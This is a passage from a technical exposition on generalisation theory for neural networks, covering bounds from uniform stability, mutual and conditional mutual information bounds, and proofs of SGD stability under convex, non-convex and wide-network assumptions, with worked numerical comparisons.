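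*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) explains why the 2002 argument gives such a loose bound. The gap is an average of n contributions, one per example, and stability makes these contributions nearly uncorrelated. The 2002 argument does not use this, so it would give the same bound even if all n contributions rose and fell together.

The near-independence leads quickly to a better result. For each i, train on S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, and let gᵢ be that network's test loss minus its loss at zᵢ, averaged over possible replacements. The network has never seen zᵢ, so gᵢ is zero on average. The mean of g₁, …, gₙ differs from the gap by at most 2ε. Changing a different example zⱼ moves gᵢ by at most 2ε, and from this it follows that the product gᵢgⱼ has an expected value of at most 4ε². The square of the mean therefore has an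 expected value of at most 4ε² + 1/n. Allowing for the difference of 2ε gives

E[gap²] ≤ 16ε² + 2/n,

which Feldman and Vondrák first proved in 2018. In the ridge example the right-hand side is 0.0018, so the typical size of the gap is at most about 0.042. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap is below 0.19 with probability at least 95 per cent.

Chebyshev's inequality becomes weak for small δ, since its bound grows as 1/√δ. At δ = 0.001, the bound is 1.34. Small values of δ matter when someone trains many candidate networks and wants a bound that holds for all of them. With a thousand candidates, the simplest way to keep the overall failure probability at 5 per cent is to set δ to 0.00005 for each. Researchers therefore later looked for bounds that grow only with ln(1/δ).

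### Four improvements

The 2018 paper also contains a bound of order √ε, which goes to zero whenever ε does. The proof uses ideas from differential privacy, the theory of limiting what an output reveals about any one person's data. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) replaced √ε with ε times logarithmic factors. Bousquet and colleagues simplified the proof and removed one of those factors. Their proof repeatedly splits the sample into halves, and each of the roughly log₂ n levels of splitting adds the same amount to the bound, so a factor of log n remained. They asked whether this factor was necessary.

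It was not. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, pair every example with an independent copy and choose between the two by a coin flip, which lets them treat the whole sample at once. They prove that for every p ≥ 2,

(E|gap|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 33pε + √(2p/n).

Applying Markov's inequality to |gap|ᵖ, which is never negative, with p = ln(1/δ) turns this into a high-probability bound that is larger by a factor of e ≈ 2.72.

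The table compares the bounds at n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The third column omits numerical constants, as most papers do when comparing rates. The last column includes them, using the 2002 bound as derived above and the conversion through Markov's inequality for the last two rows.

| Source | Bound without constants | Value without constants | Value with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | (ε√n + 1/√n) √ln(1/δ) | 1.75 | 2.47 |
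| *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* | (√ε + 1/√n) √ln(1/δ) | 0.19 | 2.56 |
| Feldman and Vondrák | ε ln n ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 1.14 | constant not specified |
| Bousquet and colleagues | ε ln n ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.29 | 39 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ε ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.05 | 2.75 |

If constants are ignored, only the 2002 bound and Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 bound are vacuous. With constants included, every bound in the table that has a definite value is vacuous, and the simple Chebyshev bound of 0.19 is tighter than all of them. The newer results describe how the gap shrinks as n grows, and their advantage can appear only at very large n. If ε = 1/√n and all constants are 1, Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 bound becomes tighter than their 2018 bound only when n exceeds ten billion. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound, with constants included, drops below 1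 at about 76,000 examples.

More detailed assumptions can give much tighter bounds. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, study linear predictors and measure how far the weights themselves move when one example changes. In the ridge example, the weights move by at most 0.01. If the inputs have length at most 1, their bound is about 0.07, including all constants. However, Feldman and Vondrák note that bounds covering all possible weights at once already work well for linear prediction.

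### Why uniform stability alone cannot do better

The sampling error of order 1/√n is unavoidable, because even a classifier that ignores its training data has a training error that differs from its test error by chance. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* constructs uniformly stable algorithms whose gap is of order ε + 1/√n with constant probability, so the dependence on ε cannot be improved either.

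That left open whether the factor ln(1/δ) next to ε was necessary. Dewasurendra (2026) proves in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* that it is, up to constants. The proof constructs a procedure whose inputs contain a huge number of random features, each equal to 1 or −1 and unrelated to the label. If a feature equals 1 more often in the training set than some high threshold, the procedure relies on it, a little more for each further occurrence, so no single example has much influence. But on rare training sets one feature passes the threshold by chance, and the training loss is then much lower than the test loss.

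This procedure is contrived to show what follows from uniform stability alone, and it needs a number of features that grows exponentially with n. If we prove a value of ε for some optimiser and then apply a general theorem, the resulting bound must include the term ε ln(1/δ). A tighter bound has to use another property of the problem, such as the curvature of the loss or the distribution of the data.

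### Faster rates for the excess loss

Some recent papers report rates of 1/n or even 1/n² for the *excess loss*, which is the test loss of the trained weights minus the lowest test loss that any weights could achieve. These rates are consistent with the 1/√n limit on the generalisation gap, because the training loss does not appear in the excess loss and so its sampling error does not limit them.

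In *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhu, Li and Liu (2024) prove that, with high probability, the excess loss is at most of order 1/n², up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate from stability arguments was log n/n. They measure how much the gradient of the loss changes when one example changes, and show that the gradient of the test loss at the trained weights is of order 1/n. Under their assumptions, the excess loss is at most proportional to the square of that gradient, which gives the 1/n² rate.

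The assumptions are demanding:

- The loss is Lipschitz, smooth and strongly convex. (For the step from stability to excess loss, a weaker condition can replace strong convexity: the excess loss must be at most a fixed multiple of the squared gradient.)
- The lowest achievable test loss is itself of order 1/n. With 10,000 examples it would have to be around 0.0001, which leaves almost no room for noisy labels.
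- The sample is large enough: n ≥ 16(β/μ)² ln(6/δ), where β is the smoothness and μ measures the strength of the convexity. For β/μ = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 766,000 examples.

SGD must also take on the order of n² steps. With 10,000 examples, that is about 100 million single-example steps, or 10,000 epochs. The bound on the gap itself stays at 1/√n, as Zhu and colleagues say.

### The converse: learnable problems have stable solutions

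Stability is sufficient for a small generalisation gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2010 that it is also, in a certain sense, necessary for learning. They call a problem *learnable* if some procedure's expected test loss approaches the lowest achievable loss as n grows, at a rate that holds for every data distribution. They showed that a problem is learnable exactly when some procedure is on-average replace-one stable and also nearly minimises the training loss.

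One direction follows from the same steps as the ridge bound. Let w* be the best fixed weights, whose expected training loss equals their test loss. A procedure that nearly minimises the training loss does about as well as w* on the training set. If the generalisation gap is also small, the procedure's test loss must be close to that of w*.

For the other direction, we can take any procedure that learns and give it only the first n^(1/4) examples, which is ten out of 10,000. Replacing any of the other 9,990 has no effect, so the on-average stability is at most 0.001. The reduced procedure also nearly minimises the loss on the full training set, because the ten examples are almost exactly a sample from the distribution that picks a training example at random, and the original procedure works for every distribution.

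The theorem therefore shows that a stable procedure exists, not that every procedure with a low test loss is stable. The stable procedure in the proof also wastes nearly all of its data. A stronger result holds for procedures that exactly minimise the training loss. Liu and colleagues credit Mukherjee and co-authors (2006) with showing that these generalise if and only if they have a form of leave-one-out stability.

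The result matters because the gap need not be small for *all* weights at once, as the older condition required. Feldman and Vondrák cite convex problems in d dimensions where some exact minimiser of the training loss has a gap √d times as large as SGD's.

### When stability explains the gap

On-average stability and the expected gap are the same number, so neither can explain the other. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hardt and Recht describe has a gap of about 14 percentage points. If that is typical for its training procedure, then putting a photograph into the training set lowers the chance of misclassifying it by about 14 points on average. This follows from the gap without any retraining. Retraining the network thousands of times to measure the effect directly would measure the gap again without explaining it.

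The ridge calculation avoids circular reasoning because it derives ε from L, λ and n, which are all known before anyone measures a test loss. The limit on the gap then follows from ε. Quantities that are not algebraically tied to the gap, such as the change in predicted probabilities on unlabelled inputs, can also be informative, but experiments are needed to show whether they track the gap.

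## What can be proved from differences between whole subsets?

Some generalisation bounds are based on how much the trained weights depend on the whole random draw of training data, rather than on the effect of replacing one example. If the weights carry little information about which examples were drawn, the network cannot, on average, do much better on those examples than on new ones.

### Information between the data and the weights

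The usual measure is the mutual information between the weights w and the training set S:

I(w; S) = E KL(p(w | S) ‖ p(w)).

Here p(w | S) is the distribution of the trained weights over seeds for one training set, and p(w) is the same distribution averaged over all training sets. A procedure that ignores its data has zero mutual information. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, trace the current interest in such bounds to Xu and Raginsky (2017), who built on work by Russo and Zou (2016). For losses between 0 and 1, their result is

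|expected gap| ≤ √(I(w; S) / (2n)).

The proof compares the real situation with one in which the weights and the data are independent.

1. Suppose we compute the "training loss" on an independent training set S′ that the network has never seen. The expected gap is then zero, and by Hoeffding's lemma the expected value of exp(t × gap) is at most exp(t²/(8n)) for any t.
2. An inequality usually credited to Donsker and Varadhan limits how much can change when S replaces S′. It gives t × (expected gap) ≤ I(w; S) + t²/(8n).
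3. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(8n I(w; S)) gives the bound. The same argument with the sign reversed covers negative gaps.

With n = 10,000, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 if the weights contain no more than 50 nats of information about the whole training set. (A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is 72 bits.)

The weakness of the bound is that I(w; S) is often infinite. The procedure that averages ten normally distributed numbers outputs a real number with infinitely many digits, all determined by the data, so the mutual information is infinite although the gap is only 0.2. The same problem arises with a neural network trained on continuous data with a fixed seed. Computers round their numbers, which makes the information finite but still too large for the bound to be useful. The bound is below 1 only if I(w; S) is less than 2n nats, or about 2.9 bits per example. If every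 training set leads to different weights, the weights determine the training set completely, so I(w; S) includes all the information in the examples, and a single photograph contains far more than 2.9 bits.

### One pick from each pair

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid infinite values by asking whether an observer could *recognise* the training examples instead of reconstructing them. Draw n pairs of examples, flip a fair coin for each pair to pick one of the two, and train on the n picks. Now show an observer all 2n examples and the trained weights. The *conditional mutual information* (CMI) is the information that the weights give this observer about the coin flips U:

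CMI = I(w; U | pairs).

Each of the n coin flips carries one bit, so the CMI is at most n bits, or n ln 2 nats, however much information each example contains. The examples left out, which Steinke and Zakynthinou call ghosts, are used only in the analysis. Two sets of picks from the same pairs share half their examples on average, as do two random halves of one pool.

For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

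|expected gap| ≤ √(2 CMI / n).

The proof follows the same steps, using the loss on each ghost minus the loss on the corresponding pick. If the weights were independent of the flips, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The differences range from −1 to 1, twice as wide a range as the losses have, so the quantity under the root is four times as large as before.

The procedure that answers "cat" to everything reveals nothing about the picks. Its CMI is zero, and the bound correctly gives a gap of zero. The procedure that stores its training photographs reveals every pick, so its CMI is n ln 2 and the bound is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous. For procedures with zero training loss, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove the sharper result

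expected test loss ≤ CMI / (n ln 2),

which gives 1 for the storing procedure, against a true value of 0.9. Between these extremes, a procedure that reveals k of its picks and nothing about the others has a CMI of k bits. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, the square-root bound is 0.12.

Conditioning on the pairs makes a large difference in one of their examples. Inputs are points on a line, and those at or above an unknown threshold have label 1. The procedure estimates the threshold as the smallest training input with label 1. If the inputs are continuous, this estimate has infinite mutual information with the data. But for an observer who knows the pairs, the estimate is the smallest input labelled 1 in the whole collection with probability 1/2, the second smallest with probability 1/4, and so on, so it carries less than 2 bits of information. (If two of these inputs belong to the same pair,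 it carries even less.) The training loss is zero, so the expected test error is at most 2/n, about twice its actual value.

These bounds limit an average, so they give weak guarantees for a single trained network. Suppose a training procedure returns a fixed network 99 per cent of the time and memorises its data the rest of the time. Its CMI is only about n/100 bits, yet one run in a hundred fails completely. Steinke and Zakynthinou conclude that CMI cannot guarantee a failure probability δ below about CMI/n. Uniform stability gives stronger guarantees for single runs because its bounds grow only with ln(1/δ).

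### From weights to predictions

CMI is always finite, but for an ordinary network trained with a fixed seed it is too large to give a useful bound. Almost every set of picks leads to slightly different weights, so the weights identify the picks and the CMI is n ln 2. Much of this information may have no effect on what the network does. For example, a procedure that learns a threshold could record its entire training set in the threshold's trailing digits without noticeably changing any prediction.

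Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore let the observer see only the network's predictions. Their most practical bound takes one pair at a time:

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E √(2 I(predictions on pair i; Uᵢ)).

The information is calculated for a fixed collection of pairs, and the expectation is over collections. Predictions are computed from the weights, so they cannot contain more information about the flips than the weights do. Harutyunyan and colleagues also prove that considering one flip at a time gives a tighter bound than considering several together.

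The observer has to see the predictions on both members of each pair. It learns nothing from the storing procedure's predictions on the ghosts alone, and hypothesis stability has the same limitation.

In one experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They fixed one collection of 20,000 pairs and trained 40 networks, each on a different selection from those pairs. The average gap was 5 percentage points and the bound was 16. With 1,000 and 5,000 pairs, the bound was also about three times the gap.

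They also trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in the MNIST dataset, with the seed fixed. For each of four training-set sizes, they did 150 runs, using five collections of pairs and 30 sets of picks from each. The bound was below 1 even with 75 training examples.

A third experiment compared the bound based on predictions with one based on weights. It used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every SGD step and so keeps the relevant information about the weights finite. After one epoch on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the generalisation gap was around 0.02, the bound based on predictions was about 0.1, and the bound based on weights was about 0.45.

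Part of the bound may be estimation error. If the predictions on a pair vary randomly between two values, independently of the pick, the true information is zero. Chance associations in 40 runs would still add about 0.13, on average, to that pair's term. Pairs whose predictions never vary add nothing.

The bound is also no substitute for a test set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, every run leaves 20,000 labelled ghosts that the network has not seen. Counting errors on them estimates the test error with a standard error below 0.4 percentage points, and Harutyunyan and colleagues measured the true gap this way. The bound is interesting mainly as a possible explanation of why the gap is small.

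### Tighter bounds that become the test error

Later papers further reduced what the observer sees. In *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022), the observer sees only the two losses on each pair. The paper also replaces the square root with formulas that work better when the training loss is low. The table assumes zero training loss and B = 0.02 nats of information per pair.

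| Bound on the test loss | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | √(2B) | 0.20 |
| Binary KL | 2 − 2e^(−B) | 0.040 |
| Zero training loss only | B / ln 2 | 0.029 |

The binary KL bound has a more general form that also allows for training errors. Hellström and Durisi repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments and found it much tighter than the square-root bound on both. On MNIST, none of the networks trained on 75, 250 or 1,000 examples made training errors, so the last formula applied and was the tightest. With 4,000 examples, some networks made errors, so that formula no longer applied.

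The advantage depends on a low training loss. In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, Wang and Mao (2023) trained linear classifiers on artificial data with ten overlapping classes, where a perfect fit was impossible. The binary KL bound was vacuous at every training-set size.

Wang and Mao's own bounds use only the *difference* between the two losses on each pair. If the loss is 0 or 1 and the training error is zero, they get an equality:

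expected test error = (average information per pair) / ln 2.

When the network makes no training errors, the two losses in a pair differ exactly when it misclassifies the ghost, and that difference identifies the pick. The storing procedure misclassifies 90 per cent of ghosts, so each pair reveals 0.9 bits on average, and the formula gives 0.9.

This equality is the tightest possible bound, but it explains nothing, because the information is just the test error in other units. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of bounds based on predictions, then losses, then loss differences, and finally losses reduced to two values. Each bound is at least as tight as the one before, and the last is exact. The closer a bound is to the exact one, the closer calculating it comes to measuring the generalisation gap directly.

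Lu and colleagues also connect the older bounds by choosing n training examples from a pool of n + m. With m = 1, the observer has to identify which example was left out, as in leave-one-out stability. As m grows without limit, knowing the pool stops helping the observer, and the bound becomes one based on ordinary mutual information.

### Where stability does better

A procedure can be stable and still reveal a good deal about its data. Harutyunyan and colleagues derive a bound from stability by way of information. Suppose that replacing a training example changes the prediction on that example by at most β, in root mean square, and that the loss changes by at most γ times the change in the prediction. For a prediction that is a single number, their theorem gives

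|expected gap| ≤ 2.83 √(γβ).

The swapping identity gives |expected gap| ≤ γβ directly. If γβ = 0.01, this bound is 0.01, while the bound derived through information is 0.28. When β is already known, using information gives a looser bound.

*Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024) reviews convex problems in which the gap goes to zero as n grows but the bounds based on mutual information or CMI do not. In these problems, any procedure with a nearly optimal test loss has to reveal a lot about its training data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues present one such problem in which uniform stability does predict the small gap.

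Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proves that on certain distributions, an accurate procedure must reveal the picks through its loss differences, even if the observer cannot see the weights. Bounds on the gap that combine this information with the range of the loss therefore cannot go to zero, although the gap itself is at most of order 1/√n for every procedure that chooses from the permitted solutions.

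### Johnson and Zhang's theorem

Johnson and Zhang combine mutual information with two quantities that researchers can measure on unlabelled inputs. Let V be the sum of inconsistency (the variation between seeds on the same data) and output instability (the variation of the seed-averaged prediction between training sets). Let I be the mutual information I(w; S). Their Theorem 2.1 states that

expected gap ≤ inf [γ² V (e^λ − λ − 1)/λ + I/(λn)],

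where the infimum (in effect, the minimum) is over all λ > 0. If I ≤ nγ²V, then λ = √(I/(nγ²V)) gives the simpler form

expected gap ≤ 2γ √(V · I / n).

The constant γ limits how much the loss can change when the class probabilities change. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and it can change by at most γ/2 times the total absolute change in those probabilities. For example, one minus the probability of the correct class is a loss with γ = 1. The error rate does not qualify, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the most probable class changes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, does not qualify either, because it is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class and so has no upper limit.

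V enters the bound because it limits how much a trained network's losses typically differ from those of a fixed predictor, the average prediction over all seeds and training sets. The fixed predictor has an expected gap of zero, so a trained network's gap can come only from these differences. The older bound assumes that the losses may vary over their full range. With n = 10,000 and γ = 1, it requires I ≤ 50 nats to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. The full formula in Johnson and Zhang's theorem allows 108 nats if V = 0.1 and 575 nats if V = 0.01.

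Neither V nor I determines the gap by itself. Networks with random initial weights may disagree widely before any training, so V can be large. But I is zero because the weights do not yet depend on the data, so the gap and the bound are also zero. The storing procedure has V equal to zero but a gap of 90 percentage points. This is consistent with the theorem because the procedure keeps exact copies of its training photographs, which makes I infinite if the inputs are continuous.

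### More seed noise lowers one factor and raises the other

Johnson and Zhang point out a trade-off in how random the training should be. More randomness spreads out the distribution of trained weights and makes it depend less on the data, which lowers I. But it also makes networks trained on the same data differ more, which raises V.

We can calculate both effects for the average of ten normally distributed numbers if we add normally distributed noise to the average. The calculation uses squared differences instead of the KL divergence, so it illustrates the trade-off but is not an application of the theorem.

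| Variance of the noise | I (nats) | Inconsistency | Output instability | V × I | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.2 | infinite | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.10 |

A little noise makes the product finite, but adding more reduces it less and less, because inconsistency rises almost as fast as the information falls. The noise adds equally to the training loss and the test loss, so the gap between them does not change. A smaller bound therefore need not mean a smaller gap, and in this example it comes with a higher test loss.

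The first row also shows why the theorem is meant for random training procedures. If training is deterministic and depends on the data, I is large or infinite and the bound is loose.

The most serious limitation is that nobody can estimate I for a deep network, because it depends on a distribution over all the weights at once. A measured value of V therefore gives no guarantee about the gap. Comparing V across training procedures is informative only to the extent that I is similar in all of them or changes in the same direction as V, and the theorem gives no conditions under which either holds.

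## Is SGD on a neural network provably stable?

SGD is provably stable when the loss is convex and smooth and training does not run too long. A neural network's loss is not convex, so theorems about networks assume other conditions instead, such as rapidly shrinking steps or a very large number of units per layer. Ordinary training rarely meets those conditions. Most of the theorems extend an argument by Hardt and colleagues that compares two training runs step by step.

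### Two runs that differ in one example

Let S and S′ be training sets that differ only in position i. We run SGD on both from the same initial weights and with the same seed, so both runs pick the same position in their training set at every step. Let δₜ be the distance between the two runs' weights after t steps. It starts at zero and can grow in two ways.

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example that S and S′ share. They then apply the same update to two different points, which multiplies the distance by at most some factor that depends on the shape of the loss.
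2. With probability 1/n, they pick position i. Each run moves by at most ηₜL, because L limits the length of the gradient, so this adds at most 2ηₜL to the distance.

After T steps, the losses of the two networks differ by at most L·δ_T on any data point, so a bound on the expected distance also bounds ε. The proof gives both networks the same seed, but the definition doesn't require this because it averages the losses over seeds.

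### Convex losses

If the loss is convex and β-smooth and no step is larger than 2/β, a gradient step never pushes two points apart. (For the bowl ½ax², the factor 1 − ηa then lies between −1 and 1.) Only the changed example can add distance:

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + 2ηₜL/n.

Adding up T steps and multiplying by L gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ.

With a constant step size, this bound is 2L²η times the number of epochs. If L = 1 and η = 0.01, it is 0.2 after ten epochs and reaches 1, where it becomes vacuous, after fifty. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Hardt and colleagues point out that older guarantees for SGD held only for a single pass over the data, whereas this one allows many.

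For strongly convex losses the bound stops growing. If μ measures the strength of the convexity and η ≤ 1/β, every step on a shared example shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ημ, so

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ημ) E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

The shrinkage cancels the growth once the distance reaches 2L/(μn), so ε ≤ 2L²/(μn) however long training lasts. This is the same bound as for the exact minimiser in ridge-style regression, with μ in place of λ. The gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit far from the minimum, so the theorem assumes that SGD projects the weights back into a bounded region after each step, which keeps L finite.

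Neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor in general. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, construct a smooth convex loss and a pair of datasets for which ε is at least (L/2n) Σ ηₜ, and a strongly convex loss for which it is at least 1/(16μn). They also note that in practice test performance does not keep getting worse as training continues, although the convex bound would allow it to. For linear models they prove an average-case bound of order 1/n that does not depend on the number of steps. It requires the training inputs to vary enough in every direction they span, but the penalty on the weights can be as weak as 1/n⁴.

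### Why non-convex losses need shrinking steps

Around a local maximum of the loss, gradient descent drives nearby points apart. If the loss is −½ax², each step multiplies the distance between two points by 1 + ηa. For a general β-smooth loss, the proof must allow for a factor of 1 + ηβ at every step, even when both runs use the same example. With ηβ = 0.001 and 500,000 steps, these factors multiply to about e⁵⁰⁰.

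Zhang and colleagues construct a smooth non-convex loss and two datasets for which instability under constant steps grows exponentially with T, so this growth is not just an artefact of the proof. They conclude that any useful theorem about deep learning with constant steps needs further assumptions about the loss or the data.

In real training, ηβ is also not small. At the edge of stability, β is at least about 2/η, so the proof's bound on the distance would have to triple at every step.

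Hardt and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by requiring step sizes ηₜ ≤ c/t for some constant c. The factors 1 + βc/t between steps t₀ and T then multiply to at most about (T/t₀)^(βc), which is polynomial in T. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that this kind of proof leads to 1/t step sizes because the product is roughly exp(β Σ ηₜ), which stays polynomial only if the sum of the step sizes grows no faster than log T.

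### The burn-in argument

The first steps are large, so shrinking the step size over time is not enough to prove stability. The proof also relies on the two runs being identical until SGD first samples the changed example.

1. Pick a step t₀ between 1 and n. The probability that SGD has met the changed example by then is at most t₀/n. In that case the proof assumes the worst, a difference of 1 in a loss that lies between 0 and 1.
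2. Otherwise the distance is still zero at step t₀, and it can grow only during the later, smaller steps. The recursion then limits the expected difference in loss at the end to 2L²/(β(n − 1)) · (T/t₀)^(βc).
3. A larger t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest near t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

Substituting this value gives

ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

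The table applies the formula to 50,000 examples and 500,000 steps, or ten epochs of single-example steps, with 2cL² = 1.

| βc | Best t₀ | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 707 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36,200 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 134,600 | 2.99 |

In the last row the best t₀ is larger than n, but the argument only holds for t₀ up to n. The bound is above 1 for every permitted t₀, so none of them gives a useful bound.

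As n grows, the bound goes to zero only if the number of epochs grows more slowly than n^(1/(βc)). For n = 50,000, n^(1/(βc)) is 50,000 when βc = 1 but 3.3 when βc = 9.

The step-size condition is the main obstacle to applying the theorem. With steps of exactly c/t, the first 707 of the 500,000 steps account for more than half of the total step length, even though SGD has seen at most 707 of the 50,000 images by then. The last nine epochs account for 17 per cent. People who train networks usually keep the step size roughly constant for many epochs or lower it much more slowly than c/t. When Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, steps proportional to 1/√t gave faster training and higher test accuracy than steps proportional to 1/t.

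Zhang and colleagues later tightened the non-convex bound for small βc. If SGD shuffles the data and cycles through it, ε is at most of order (T/n)^(βc)/n. If SGD draws examples at random, the bound has an extra factor of log n. For βc = 0.5 and ten epochs, the dependence on T and n falls from 79/n to 3.2/n. They also prove a matching lower bound for βc below 0.1. The tighter bound still requires the same condition on the step size.

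### Using the curvature at the starting point

The constant β is set by the most sharply curved point in weight space, which SGD may never visit. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore bound on-average stability, which allows the result to depend on the data distribution and the initial weights. Their non-convex theorem replaces β with a quantity of at most the same order, which combines the average curvature at the initial weights with terms for the initial test loss and the noise in the gradients.

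The bound is therefore tighter when SGD starts in a flat region with a low loss, so one could compare several pre-trained networks on flatness and loss before choosing one to train further. For convex losses, the bound is zero if SGD starts at the best possible weights and its gradients have no noise. Uniform stability cannot give such a result because it has to hold for the worst data distribution.

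Kuzborskij and Lampert trained a convolutional network with 18,000 weights on MNIST and found their bound about ten times tighter than that of Hardt and colleagues. They estimated the constants as the largest values seen during training, L ≈ 79 and β ≈ 1,692. With these values, the bound of Hardt and colleagues for one pass over 60,000 images is 0.07 when c = 0.001 and 0.98 when c = 0.1.

However, the experiment does not satisfy the newer theorem's conditions. The theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, about 0.0006, and at most 1/(16β² ln² T), which is below one billionth for any run of more than about a hundred steps. With steps that small, the weights would move by less than a millionth in an epoch. The comparison shows which formula gives the smaller number but guarantees nothing about the trained network. The theorem also covers only a single pass over the data.

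### Losses with kinks

The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs max(0, x). Its slope jumps at zero, so a network that uses it does not have a smooth loss. Without smoothness, a gradient step on a shared example can push two runs apart even when the loss is convex. Take the loss |w| and two runs at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. With a step size of 0.1, each run crosses zero, and the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198.

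Convexity still limits how far the two runs separate. To first order, the two gradients on a shared example never push the runs apart, so a step on that example adds at most (2ηL)² to the *squared* distance. Over T steps this can add up to a distance of 2ηL√T, which does not shrink as n grows. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and 500,000 steps, this distance is 14. According to Zhang and colleagues, Bassily and co-authors (2020) constructed a non-smooth convex loss to show that the analysis without smoothness is tight.

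### Full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, so the changed example contributes to every step with weight 1/n, rather than to one step in n with full weight as in SGD. For smooth convex losses, this gives the same recursion and the same bound, without averaging over seeds.

Full-batch training removes the burn-in period for non-convex losses, since the two runs separate at the first step. With βc = 1 and 2cL² = 1, the recursion gives a bound of T/n. For n = 50,000, the bound is 0.1 after 5,000 full-batch steps and 10 after 500,000.

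Some theorems allow constant step sizes. Ma and colleagues list three, including one for full-batch gradient descent by Nikolakakis and co-authors (2022). All three assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the excess training loss is at most a fixed multiple of the squared gradient norm, so every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. A network with several layers and no bias terms violates this condition when all its weights are zero, because the gradient there is zero but the loss is usually far above its minimum. The condition could still hold along the path that training takes, but that would need a separate proof.

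### Networks that stay near their initial weights

In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights can be enough to fit the data. While the weights stay close to their initial values, the network's output is almost a linear function of them, and a convex loss applied to a linear model is convex. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, use a version of this idea for networks with one hidden layer of m units. They prove that wherever the training loss has negative curvature, the size of that curvature is at most a constant times (training loss)/√m. The loss is therefore closer to convex when the network is wider or the training loss is lower. In a recursion like the one above, the growth factor at step t is about 1 + η · constant · (training loss)/√m.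 Their training loss falls roughly as 1/t, so the growth factor can approach 1 without the shrinking step sizes that Hardt and colleagues needed.

The theorem limits the generalisation gap to order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, after about n full-batch steps of constant size. The width only has to grow like log⁴ n. An earlier stability analysis by Richards and Rabbat (2021) needed a width of order T² and gave a weaker bound of order T/n.

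The assumptions are nevertheless restrictive:

- The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU.
- Training changes only the first layer.
- There are two classes, and the network must be able to fit any sample almost perfectly while staying near its initial weights. The main example is data that a linear rule separates with a margin.

The constants are also large. With a tanh activation, inputs of length at most 1 and n = T = 10,000, the width condition requires about 280 million hidden units, even with the largest possible margin, where every input is one of two opposite points. The bound on the gap is then 0.81, which is higher than the logistic loss of a network that gives both classes a probability of one half (0.69).

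Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extend the approach to deep networks in which training changes every layer. Their bound has a simple form:

expected gap ≤ (2.2/n) × (sum of the training losses over all steps).

If the training loss averages 0.1 over 1,000 steps and n = 12,000, the bound is 0.018. Taheri and colleagues compared the formula with the measured gap for networks with two hidden layers, trained to separate two classes of images from MNIST or FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing images). The largest experiment used 12,000 training images and a network with 500 units per layer and about 600,000 weights. The predicted and measured curves were close.

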